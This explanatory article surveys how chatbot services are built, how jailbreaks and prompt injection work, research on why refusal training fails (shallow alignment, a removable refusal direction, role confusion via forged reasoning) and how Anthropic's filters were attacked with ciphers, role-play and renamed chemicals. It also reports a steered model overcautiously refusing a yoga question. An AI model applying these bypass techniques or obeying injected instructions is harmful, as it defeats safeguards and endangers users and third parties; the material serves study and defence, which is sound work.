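# Jailbreak prompts, chatbot safety filters and the confidentiality of user data

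## What a jailbreak is and how a chatbot service is built

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a chatbot to produce what its developer trained or configured it to withhold. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn from an enormous body of writing and then continue a text one small piece at a time. Models learn some things that their developers don't want them to repeat to whoever asks, such as how to make a nerve agent or write a convincing fraud letter. Developers therefore put safeguards around the model, and jailbreakers look for wordings that get past them. Jailbreaking usually requires only typing, without special software or access to the company's computers.

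People also give these chatbots a great deal of private material. They paste in medical letters and contracts, and some connect a chatbot to their email. Whether this material stays confidential is a separate question from whether a jailbreak can get past the safeguards that stop the chatbot from writing something dangerous. Both depend on the parts that make up a chatbot service.

### Where the word comes from

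The term "jailbreak" came to chatbots from phones. After Apple released the iPhone in 2007, some owners found ways to remove limits in its operating system so they could run software Apple had not approved, and they called this jailbreaking. Owners of games consoles later adopted the term. It may go back further, to Unix computers, where an administrator can confine a program to one part of the file system, called a "jail". Security engineers class jailbreaking as a form of privilege escalation, in which someone gains powers over a system that its maker or administrator meant to withhold.

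OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within weeks users were sharing prompts called "Do Anything Now", or DAN. Users told the chatbot to play a character with no rules, then asked the character a forbidden question. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists DAN under role-play in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

The word "jailbreak" is borrowed from phones and fits chatbots only loosely. Jailbreaking a phone changes its software at least until the next update, whereas a jailbreak prompt leaves the model unchanged, so it still refuses the same request from everyone else. There is also no administrator account to take over. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) keeps the term "privilege escalation", but uses "privilege" to mean the model's willingness to use abilities it already has.

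### One message through the service

Suppose a patient has connected a chatbot to her email and asks it to summarise the latest letter from her clinic and find the date of her appointment. Services differ in the details, but her message goes through roughly these stages.

It arrives first at an account, which holds her name and email address, her past conversations and, on many services, "memories", which are notes that the service carries over from one conversation to the next. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, encrypts users' data both on its way to the servers and in storage. This protects the data from someone who taps the connection or steals a disk, but not from the company's own systems, which have to decrypt the text to process it. If her employer supplied the account, or if she is using another firm's app that runs on Claude, the employer or firm controls her personal data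 instead of Anthropic, according to a clause of Anthropic's privacy policy reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. She would have to check the employer's or firm's own policy to learn who there can read her conversations.

Next the service places the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, before the patient's text, as it does in each conversation. The operator is whoever runs the application: sometimes the model's developer, sometimes a business that rents the model to build, for example, a shop's customer-service bot. A system prompt might specify what the application is for, what tone to take and which subjects to avoid. In its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) split this layer into "system" messages from OpenAI itself and "developer" messages from the business that built the application. Users typically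 see neither and may not know that they exist. The business may not know what OpenAI's system messages contain. If a business built the application, nothing hides the patient's words from it, because her message and the model's answer both pass through its software.

OpenAI trains its models to follow system messages over developer messages, and developer messages over user messages, when they conflict. Text from a web page or a file has no authority, so the model should treat any instructions in it as information. OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec but kept the layers. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), in the edition of 29 October 2026 OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both.

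All of this then goes to the model as one long text called the context, which is everything the model can read when it writes an answer: the system prompt, the memories, the earlier turns of the conversation, the new message, and any files or search results. When a ChatGPT conversation exceeds the context's maximum length, OpenAI shortens the history, giving priority to the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts remain.

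The model's ranking of messages depends entirely on its training. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses of these applications to the fact that instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C writes that the model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the most likely next piece of text from the text so far.

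Many services check the message with an input filter before the model answers. A filter is a classifier, a program separate from the model that checks whether a prompt or an answer is harmful and blocks it if so. The patient's question about her clinic is harmless, so the filter lets it through. The filter processes the question, but no person sees it at this stage.

Then the model itself runs. Its developer built it in stages, and NIST describes the usual order. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge quantity of raw internet data. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from a much smaller set of good answers. After that, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns from their choices to score answers, and the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Refusal training, which is part of this later work, makes the model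 itself decline certain requests. The model has usually acquired the underlying knowledge in pre-training, and refusal training teaches it when to withhold that knowledge, which is one reason the right prompt can still bring it out.

A model does not change when it answers, so reading the patient's letter does not make the letter part of the model. The letter could become part of a later model if the company trains on her conversation. OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts, depending on the user's settings, but by default does not train on content from business accounts. Some models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, which the user and the business running the application see only in summary, if at all.

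To answer this particular question, the model needs the letter, and for that it calls a tool. A tool is a program that the model can use, such as a web search, a calendar or a mailbox. The mechanism is quite simple:

1. A system or developer message lists the available tools and the format for calling each one.
2. The model writes a message in that format, addressed to the tool. Here it might be a search of the mailbox for the clinic's name.
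3. The software around the model runs the search and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model runs again on the longer text, and either calls another tool or writes its answer.

A connected assistant is a chatbot that can do this with its user's mail, files or accounts. Whoever runs a tool receives whatever the model puts into the call, so a web search that included the name of the patient's illness would pass it to a search company. Tool results can also give the model text written by other people. The mailbox search may return other emails along with the clinic's letter, and anyone who knows the patient's address can email her. Some calls, such as those that send a message or delete a file, are hard to reverse.

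An output filter may check the model's answer for harmful content before the user sees it, just as the input filter checks the user's text. A summary of a clinic letter is not harmful content, so it passes.

The service also keeps records. David C advises operators to log enough to notice an attack, potentially including all of the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. This is sound security practice, but it means that a copy of the patient's letter may be in a log that people can read, as well as in her mailbox. At OpenAI, a limited number of authorised staff and outside contractors may look at users' content to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix faults, to handle legal matters, and to improve the models unless the user has opted out. By default, Anthropic's employees cannot read conversations on personal accounts. They can do so if a user agrees to share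 data along with feedback, or if designated safety staff need to review conversations to enforce the company's usage rules. Google tells Gemini users that human reviewers, some of them from its service providers, look at some of the data it collects, and asks users not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes automated systems that flag possible violations, human reviewers who judge the context, and referral to the police in some cases. Under its policy on government requests, OpenAI (2026) discloses user data only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI removes a deleted chat from its systems within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the user's identity or has to keep it for security or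 legal reasons. It may also keep a "temporary" chat, which never appears in the user's history, for up to 30 days.

### Jailbreak, prompt injection and data breach

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), the programmer who popularised the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, complained that he kept seeing people use it when they meant jailbreaking. The clearest way to distinguish them is to ask who acts, against whom, and what is lost.

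In a jailbreak, the user acts against the developer's rules, which may come from training or from the system prompt. The developer loses control over what the model produces, and any harm usually falls on a third person, such as the target of a fraud letter. Some jailbreaks unlock a single behaviour, while a universal jailbreak uses one technique to get the model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. NIST classifies jailbreaking as "misuse" and lists attacks on privacy separately, which makes sense because someone who gets a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock hasn't taken anyone's data.

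In prompt injection, a third party acts against the user by hiding instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The model follows them as if the user had given them. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so without the recruiter's knowledge. An attack on a connected assistant can do the user more harm. For example, an email in the patient's inbox could instruct the assistant to forward her other mail to a stranger. Brodt and colleagues point out that such attacks also scale, because one poisoned page can reach every user whose assistant retrieves it.

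In practice, the terms overlap. Willison's definition of prompt injection, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reprints, depends on trusted and untrusted text being joined, whoever wrote the untrusted part. NIST and Brodt and colleagues therefore also speak of "direct" prompt injection, in which the user overrides the operator's instructions. This is very close to jailbreaking, which probably explains much of the confusion. They call the kind that works against the user "indirect". An attacker can combine the two techniques by hiding a jailbreak in a web page to get an assistant to do something it would otherwise refuse. Often the attacker doesn't need the jailbreak, because searching a mailbox and sending an email are routine tasks for the assistant, and it may not refuse an injected instruction to do them.

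In a data breach, information reaches someone who is not authorised to have it. The breach may be caused by an intruder, a dishonest employee or an engineer who left a database open by mistake. It harms the people whose information it is. A breach need not involve the model, since a thief can copy stored conversations from a server without sending a prompt. A prompt injection that forwards the patient's mail to a stranger is also a breach. A contractor who reads the patient's conversation under the company's published terms is not committing a breach, even though this might surprise the patient.

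These cases involve output safety and confidentiality. Output safety means that a system does not produce harmful content. Refusal training and filters are meant to provide it, and a successful jailbreak is a failure of it. Confidentiality means that information reaches only people authorised to have it. It applies to every copy of the patient's letter, whether in her mailbox, the model's context or a log.

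## Why trained refusals give way to known prompting techniques

Refusal training makes a model less likely to answer certain requests. Each example of declining a request, and each reward for declining one, slightly adjusts the model's parameters. After training, a refusal is the most likely continuation when a request resembles those the model was trained to decline. The model still has its knowledge from pre-training, and no fixed rule blocks access to it. A jailbreaker only needs a prompt that makes some other continuation more likely than a refusal, and many such prompts exist.

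Researchers have proposed several explanations for why trained refusals give way to known prompting techniques. The best known date from 2023 and 2024 and are based on models that are now far out of date, but later work has kept most of these explanations, with corrections.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed in *Jailbroken* that safety training has two weaknesses. The first is "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. A prompt can set these goals against each other, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or writing an unlikely continuation of the prompt. The second is "mismatched generalisation". Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in an odd format without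 having learned to refuse requests in that format.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* reports tests of 30 jailbreak methods on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers took 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing and labelled the answers by hand. To test competing objectives, where following instructions conflicts with refusing harmful requests, they told GPT-4 to begin its answer with an enthusiastic phrase. It then answered 22% of the requests (seven of the 32), compared with 3% when the requests were sent without added instructions. When told to begin with an ordinary greeting instead, it answered 6%. It answered 25% when told to avoid the usual vocabulary of a refusal, and none when those instructions were reversed to encourage apology. The effect therefore came from what the added instructions asked for, since extra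 text alone did little.

The test of mismatched generalisation used Base64, a standard way of writing computer data as ordinary characters, which looks like gibberish to a person. When the requests were encoded and the models were asked for encoded answers, GPT-4 answered 34% of them and Claude v1.3 answered 38%. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the input. The more capable models were less safe here because they had learned to read Base64 but their refusal training didn't cover it. The pattern was different for a popular persona prompt from a public jailbreak-sharing site, which got GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer 97% of the requests, GPT-4 to answer 75% and Claude to answer none.

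Attacks that combined techniques worked best. One combination of several simple techniques succeeded on 94% of the 32 requests with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude. An attacker who could choose any of 28 techniques for each request would have succeeded on all 32 with both models. Wei and colleagues also tested 317 requests they had not looked at while designing the attacks. At least one of the three best techniques succeeded on 96% of these with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

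Wei and colleagues acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect, because they could not see how OpenAI and Anthropic had trained these models. Later papers still use their two categories. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) builds on them, but notes that researchers still have a poor understanding of why safeguards fail against particular attacks. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining techniques that a model resists when each is used alone, and presents the results as confirmation.

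Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, think that gaps in safety training only partly explain why jailbreaks work. Across 20 open models, they found that a jailbreak's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models represented harmless prompts similarly. They infer a deeper flaw in how models represent text. This is plausible, although two models that represent text similarly may also have similar gaps in their safety training.

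Competing objectives caused a political dispute in June 2026 (accounts collected in Willison, 2026). Katie Moussouris, a security expert who had read the White House's report, said that researchers gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 some code with known flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then turned its fixes into scripts that tested the patches. The US government treated this as a jailbreak and on 12 June ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to the model. Moussouris said the model had worked as intended, because a developer can't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software. The two requests drew on nearly the same skill, and the model's refusal depended on how the researchers described the task.

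### Refusals concentrated in the first words

The enthusiastic opening phrase in Wei and colleagues' test suggests that much depends on how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model reads and writes.

Qi and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on 330 harmful requests. The chat version, which has refusal training, began its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The base version, which has no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. The researchers then started the base model's answers with a stock refusal phrase and let it continue. With the most effective phrase, its rate of harmful answers fell to 2.1%. Even a model without refusal training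 will continue a refusal that has already begun, because that is how such texts usually go. Training can therefore make a model look safe just by teaching it to open with a refusal phrase.

To see whether developers' training had taken this shortcut, they compared the trained and untrained versions token by token over a set of harmful answers. The two models' predictions differed sharply for the first few tokens and much less after that. The arithmetic shows why this is enough to pass an ordinary test. The probability of a harmful answer h to a request x is a product:

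P(h | x) = P(first token of h | x) × P(rest of h | x, first token of h)

The probability of a given answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. If training pushes the first probability close to zero, the answer becomes very unlikely, even if the second probability hasn't changed. But if something else supplies the first token, only the second probability matters, and the rest of the answer is as likely to follow as it was before training.

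Qi and colleagues suggested why refusal training stops at the opening of an answer. People who write example answers don't naturally write a refusal that starts halfway through a harmful explanation. By the time the developer rewards or penalises the model's own answers, the model has learned to open with a refusal. It therefore almost never produces a harmful opening, and is almost never penalised for what would follow one.

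In one study, researchers wrote the opening of a harmful answer into a chat model's reply. The model went on to give a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when they supplied five tokens and 57.0% when they supplied 40. They then trained it further on 256 artificial examples in which an answer starts out harmful and turns into a refusal, and those rates fell to 2.8% and 4.5%. On the same set of requests, the success rate of suffixes found by automated search fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. Another attack samples many answers at different randomness settings to find one that doesn't open with a refusal. Its success rate fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on those requests, and from 84.3% to 1.0% on a different set. This training therefore also helped against attacks it wasn't built for, though by varying amounts, and the test covered only one small model.

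Later work supports this explanation and makes the problem look more fixable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a staged training method that suppresses unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method, summed over the whole answer. The gain lasts well past the opening, with average suppression between the 20th and 100th tokens rising from 3.3 to 9.0 on the study's scale. The shallowness therefore seems to come from the training method and not from a fixed property of language models.

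*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that as a harmful answer gets longer, the model's internal state becomes easier to distinguish from its state during a harmless one. This signal appears mainly when researchers insert one of the special markers that normally open the assistant's turn, and is much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. A model partway through a harmful answer may therefore have the information it would need to stop, but not use it well during ordinary generation.

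### A direction for refusal

Other researchers have looked for a representation of refusal inside the model. A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. Each list is a point in a high-dimensional space, so researchers can look for a direction in that space associated with a particular behaviour, such as refusal.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one in 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model, averaged the activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other to get a direction r. If x is the activation at some point in the model, and r̂ is r scaled to length one, they could erase the direction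 by removing whatever part of x lay along it:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

When Arditi and colleagues erased the direction everywhere, the models stopped refusing many harmful requests. Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless requests. One declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Someone who holds a copy of the model can make the erasure permanent, for less than $5 in the case of a 70-billion-parameter model. A ChatGPT user can't do this, but a prompt can have a similar effect. Arditi and colleagues took a string of text that made the small model Qwen 1.8B answer harmful requests and appended it to 128 such requests. The refusal direction almost vanished from the activations, which came to look like those for harmless requests. A random string of the same length had no such effect. Attention heads are components that draw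 information from earlier parts of the text. With the string in place, the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction drew mostly on the string and much less on the harmful request.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that this part of the study covers only one model and one string. They also said they didn't know what the direction represented, which might be refusal or something like "harm" or "danger".

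Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions, according to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. The models represent harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the markers just after it. Some jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction while the harmfulness direction stays active. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and reported a similar structure in other model families. It hypothesizes that some jailbreaks exploit this divergence.

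Two papers have also corrected the claim that a single direction controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), compared 11 sets of prompts that a model might decline, including requests for help with crime, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The directions for these sets were clearly distinct, with typical similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Yet pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, making it refuse more harmful requests and more harmless ones. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the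 sets unrelated to safety.

Arditi and colleagues underestimated how complex models' representation of refusal is, but they were roughly right that a simple intervention can switch much of it off. All this evidence comes from open models, most of them small. Nobody outside the leading companies can check whether those companies' largest models work the same way.

### Role confusion

A newer explanation concerns how a model identifies who is speaking. Software around the model inserts markers that label each part of the context as the system prompt, the user's message, the model's own hidden reasoning, its answer, or tool output. Developers train models to give these roles different authority and to treat their own reasoning as something to act on. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that models judge a text's role more by its style than by its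 markers.

To measure which role a model assigns to a piece of text, the researchers first took ordinary passages from the web and wrapped each one in the markers for all five roles in turn. Then they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's activations which markers were around a token. Because the wording was the same each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers.

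They applied the probe to a chat about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct markers in place, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. With every marker removed, the figure was 83%. With the whole conversation inside the user's markers, it was 85% again, and the reasoning had only a 2% probability of being user text. They then ran a similar test on four open models, using users' messages from 200 real conversations. Even inside the markers for a tool's output, these messages kept a 76 to 88% probability of being user text.

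If a model identifies roles by their style, an attacker should be able to gain a role's authority by imitating its style. Ye and colleagues tested this with forged reasoning. They had another model write a short passage in the target's reasoning style, concluding that the rules allowed the request, and added it to the user message containing the request. They sent 313 harmful requests this way to six OpenAI models (gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini and three sizes of GPT-5). Without the forgery, success rates were between 0 and 4%, both for the plain requests and for the standard jailbreaks that OpenAI had tested. With it, they exceeded 80% on both gpt-oss models and o4-mini, and ranged from 17 to 52% on the GPT-5 models. The attack also succeeded on three models from other developers, at rates of 92% on GLM-4.6, 84% on Kimi-K2-Instruct and 74% on Minimax-M2.

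Forgeries that justified the answer with something absurd, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, against 63% for plausible ones. Style mattered much more. When Ye and colleagues had each forgery rewritten in ordinary prose with the same argument, average success across the six models fell from 61% to 10%, with a sharp drop on every model. This is the most telling result in the paper, because a model weighing the argument should have responded to both versions in much the same way.

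They also changed one feature of the style at a time on gpt-oss-20b. Turning the clipped, fragmentary sentences into standard ones cut success from 61% to 26%, and replacing a single two-word phrase cut it to 42%. (The starting figure is puzzling, since they report more than 80% for the same model elsewhere, so the relative drops are probably more reliable than the levels.)

Before the model had written anything, the probe could also predict which attacks would work. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the group whose forged text scored lowest as reasoning to 90% in the group that scored highest. Half of these attempts used the rewritten forgeries, which scored low and mostly failed, so this partly repeats the rewriting result. Ye and colleagues found more independent support in a test of ordinary prompt injection, where they kept the malicious command fixed and changed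 only the text that introduced it. The success rate rose from 2% to 70% as the command scored higher as user text.

Role confusion also helps connect the other explanations. Qi and colleagues had to write directly into the model's reply to get past its refusal. Forged reasoning in an ordinary message has a similar effect, because the model treats the user's text as a conclusion it has already reached.

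Ye and colleagues took internal measurements from only four open models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, because a probe needs access to a model's activations. They could observe only the behaviour of GPT-5 and o4-mini. They also apply their explanation only to jailbreaks that imitate a more trusted role, which many jailbreaks don't do.

### The known techniques by weakness

Most publicly known techniques use one or two of these weaknesses. The sorting is loose, because the most effective prompts combine several techniques.

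Nested fiction and personas such as DAN rely mainly on competing objectives. Once the model has taken on a character, or begun a story in which a character explains something, a refusal would break the role. Nesting one story inside another also makes the request look less like the plain requests in refusal training. Jasmine Cui, one of the role-confusion researchers, who has tested models for leading laboratories, told MIT Technology Review that she once got a model to reveal things it shouldn't by having it pretend to be drunk (*A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack*, 2026).

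Social persuasion also puts helpfulness in conflict with safety. The user gives a reason to comply, such as a research purpose, a professional role or an emergency, and the model usually cannot check it. Cui said she persuaded an earlier version of Claude to show her how to build a weapon by arguing that the military was already using it.

In gradual escalation, the user starts with harmless questions and asks for slightly more at each turn. No single message looks much worse than the one before it, and the model's earlier answers, which are now in the context, make another answer the natural continuation. The technique probably works much like the supplied openings in Qi and colleagues' experiment, but spread over a whole conversation.

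A user can also fill a long context with many invented exchanges in which an assistant answers forbidden questions, then ask a forbidden question of their own. Models pick up patterns from examples in their context, which is normally useful, but here the pattern is answering forbidden questions. Ye and colleagues count this as role confusion because the invented exchanges imitate the assistant's own past answers.

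Prompts in unusual encodings, languages or verse exploit mismatched generalisation. The model can work out what the user wants, but the text looks unlike the requests it learned to refuse. Languages with little written material online are a common choice because safety training is likely to cover them thinly. The technique works better when the model can read the prompt easily. GPT-4 mostly failed to understand requests in a simple letter-substitution cipher, but Wei and colleagues warned in 2023 that later models might manage it.

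Refusals are concentrated in the first words of a reply, so an attacker can try to avoid one by writing those words for the model. This requires a service that lets customers write the start of the reply, a feature some AI companies have offered businesses for controlling the format of answers. In a 2025 report that Willison quotes, Anthropic found such attacks "sometimes effective" on Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. Developers could try them through Anthropic's programming interface, but users of the Claude app could not.

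Automated search replaces the human jailbreaker with a program. In 2023, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety introduced a well-known method, announced in Carnegie Mellon's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. The program repeatedly alters a string at the end of a request and keeps the changes that make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. Qi and colleagues point out that targeting only the beginning of the reply works because the refusal is concentrated there. The resulting strings usually make no sense to a person. Other programs have one language model write readable attacks on another and revise them after each reply.

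### Whether more training can fix it

Developers already train their models on known attacks, but it is disputed whether this can ever block attacks unlike those in the training set. Wei and colleagues thought it insufficient. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role-play, and it refused every role-play jailbreak in their test, and even a harmless request in the same role-play format. Yet every harmful request in their main set still succeeded with other techniques.

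Ye and colleagues argue that today's defences against forged passages mostly work by recognising text that resembles attacks from the model's training, so new wording may get through. A model could instead resist a forged passage, whatever its wording, by registering that the passage came from the user. In a June 2026 write-up, they accept that leading closed models now mostly withstand forged reasoning, but they think these models have become suspicious of anything that reads like reasoning, including their own. If so, the models would be less able to rely on their own conclusions, and their written reasoning would be a poorer guide to what they do next. This worry is reasonable, but for closed models it remains a guess because Ye and colleagues can't inspect the models' activations.

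Cui told MIT Technology Review that this kind of training amounts to giving a model a list of things not to do, and that no such list is complete. She said that GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, had still given her instructions about suicide. Schneier and Raghavan (2026) likewise conclude in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* that resistance to injection "requires fundamental advances in AI science".

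OpenAI replies that it can generate new attacks faster than outsiders can. It had already described a smaller version of this approach for its web browser, Atlas. There, it used automated testing to find a new class of prompt injection, then retrained the browser's model against it. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack other models. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack succeeds, while the models it attacks earn one for resisting and finishing their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find different attacks. It succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios outside its training, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI then used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6.

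An early version of GPT-Red discovered forged reasoning on its own. According to OpenAI, these attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, its newest model when it published the results in July 2026. OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of the prompt injections that GPT-Red placed directly in its input. OpenAI tested for excessive refusals and reported no loss of normal abilities. This counts against the idea that resistance must make a model less useful, although it doesn't show how the model resists.

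These large improvements weaken the claim that training can only counter attacks that people have already found. But the 0.05% figure measures resistance to the same attacker that supplied the training, so it doesn't measure how the model would fare against a technique that GPT-Red has never found. The results also concern prompt injection, and OpenAI gives no comparable figures for nested fiction or slow escalation by a user who wants a forbidden answer. Florian Tramèr, a computer scientist at ETH Zürich who was not involved in either project, told MIT Technology Review that leading models are now much harder to inject, but that this may not be enough for highly sensitive uses. OpenAI itself does not rely on training alone and plans to keep using GPT-Red alongside human and outside testers, layered safeguards and real-time monitoring.

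## How separate filters work and what they miss

A filter has a simpler job than the chatbot it guards because it only has to score how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. A jailbreaker who faces both refusal training and a filter needs wording that gets an answer from the model and a low score from the filter.

The best documented filters are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company described in early 2025 and rebuilt in January 2026. Nearly all the figures on them come from Anthropic's own papers, although the company paid outsiders to do much of the test attacking.

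### How developers train a filter

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained their filters mostly on artificial examples. They started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what to block and what to allow. The version for chemical weapons listed buying restricted chemicals as blocked and explaining high-school chemistry as allowed. A model without refusal training then wrote prompts on the listed subjects and answers to them. The researchers multiplied these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent new attacks, and added harmless text from contractors.

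The allowed list proved essential for keeping false alarms down. The method also makes the filter fairly quick to update, because developers can edit the rules and generate new examples when a new danger or technique appears.

The 2025 system used two filters, both language models retrained for the task. The input filter classified the prompt as a whole. Sharma and colleagues also trained it to block prompts that set up a private code for the answer, because an answer in code could get past a filter that checks only answers.

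The output filter has a harder task. Chatbots show an answer while they are still writing it, so the filter has to judge text that isn't finished. After each token it produces a new score:

s(k) = P(the whole answer is harmful | its first k tokens)

Each answer in the training data has a single label, harmful or harmless, and training penalises the filter at every token k for the gap between its score s(k) and that label. In use, the service stops the answer as soon as s(k) passes a threshold. It can't take back words it has already sent, so the outcome depends on the highest score so far. Training therefore shifts gradually from comparing the label with the current score to comparing it with this maximum.

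Some harmful text still reaches the user before the filter stops the answer. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases the part it had already sent was harmful on its own.

### Where to set the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two filters and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit let the filters raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Another allowed an increase of up to 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of questions designed to expose needless refusals.

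Because harmful requests are rare, a filter that wrongly flags even 0.5% of harmless requests can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 10,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest.

- Harmful requests flagged: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- Harmless requests flagged: 0.005 × 9,999,000 = 49,995
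- Share of flagged requests that are harmful: 990 ÷ 50,985 = 1.9%

The filter flags about 51,000 requests, and only about 2% of them are harmful. If the service refuses them all, it turns away about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one it stops. If it sends them to human reviewers, confidentiality suffers because nearly all the conversations they read will belong to people who asked for nothing harmful. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.05% while still catching 99% of harmful requests would leave about 6,000 flags, and roughly one in six would be harmful.

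### Attacks on the 2025 filters

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else. They used HackerOne, which runs reward schemes for finding security flaws, to invite 405 people to attack it, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400) trying to make it answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

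None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gave. When the researchers required a similar level of detail to the unguarded model's, no report succeeded on more than five questions. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was not viable as a product.

The second version was much more practical. Sharma and colleagues retrained smaller filters to block information about chemical weapons and tested them on automatically generated jailbreak prompts. Claude with refusal training alone answered 86% of these. With the filters added, it answered 4.4%, the figure given in Anthropic's public summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The 86% is high partly because the researchers had removed prompts that failed even on a model without refusal training.

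In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In February 2025 Anthropic gave the public a week to try to get a filtered version of Claude to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The methods that worked best included ciphers, role-play and replacing the names of dangerous chemicals with harmless ones. Participants had an advantage over real attackers because they learned from an automatic grader whether each answer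 was detailed enough. A real attacker without expertise would have to follow the instructions to find out.

Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs a good answer at each one. In their simple model, an unguarded chatbot gives a 95% chance of success at each step. With the filters, a skilled jailbreaker gets a full answer 60% of the time and a partial answer, which gives a 50% chance of success, 40% of the time. The average chance per step is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 77%. Over 50 steps, the filters reduce the chance of completing the process from about 8% to about 2 in a million.

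The researchers call this an illustration, and it probably exaggerates the benefit a good deal, because a real person could notice that a step had failed and ask again. Still, the model shows why a filter that often lets partial answers through could be worth having against a long and difficult project. It is much less reassuring about harms that need only one good answer.

### The January 2026 successor

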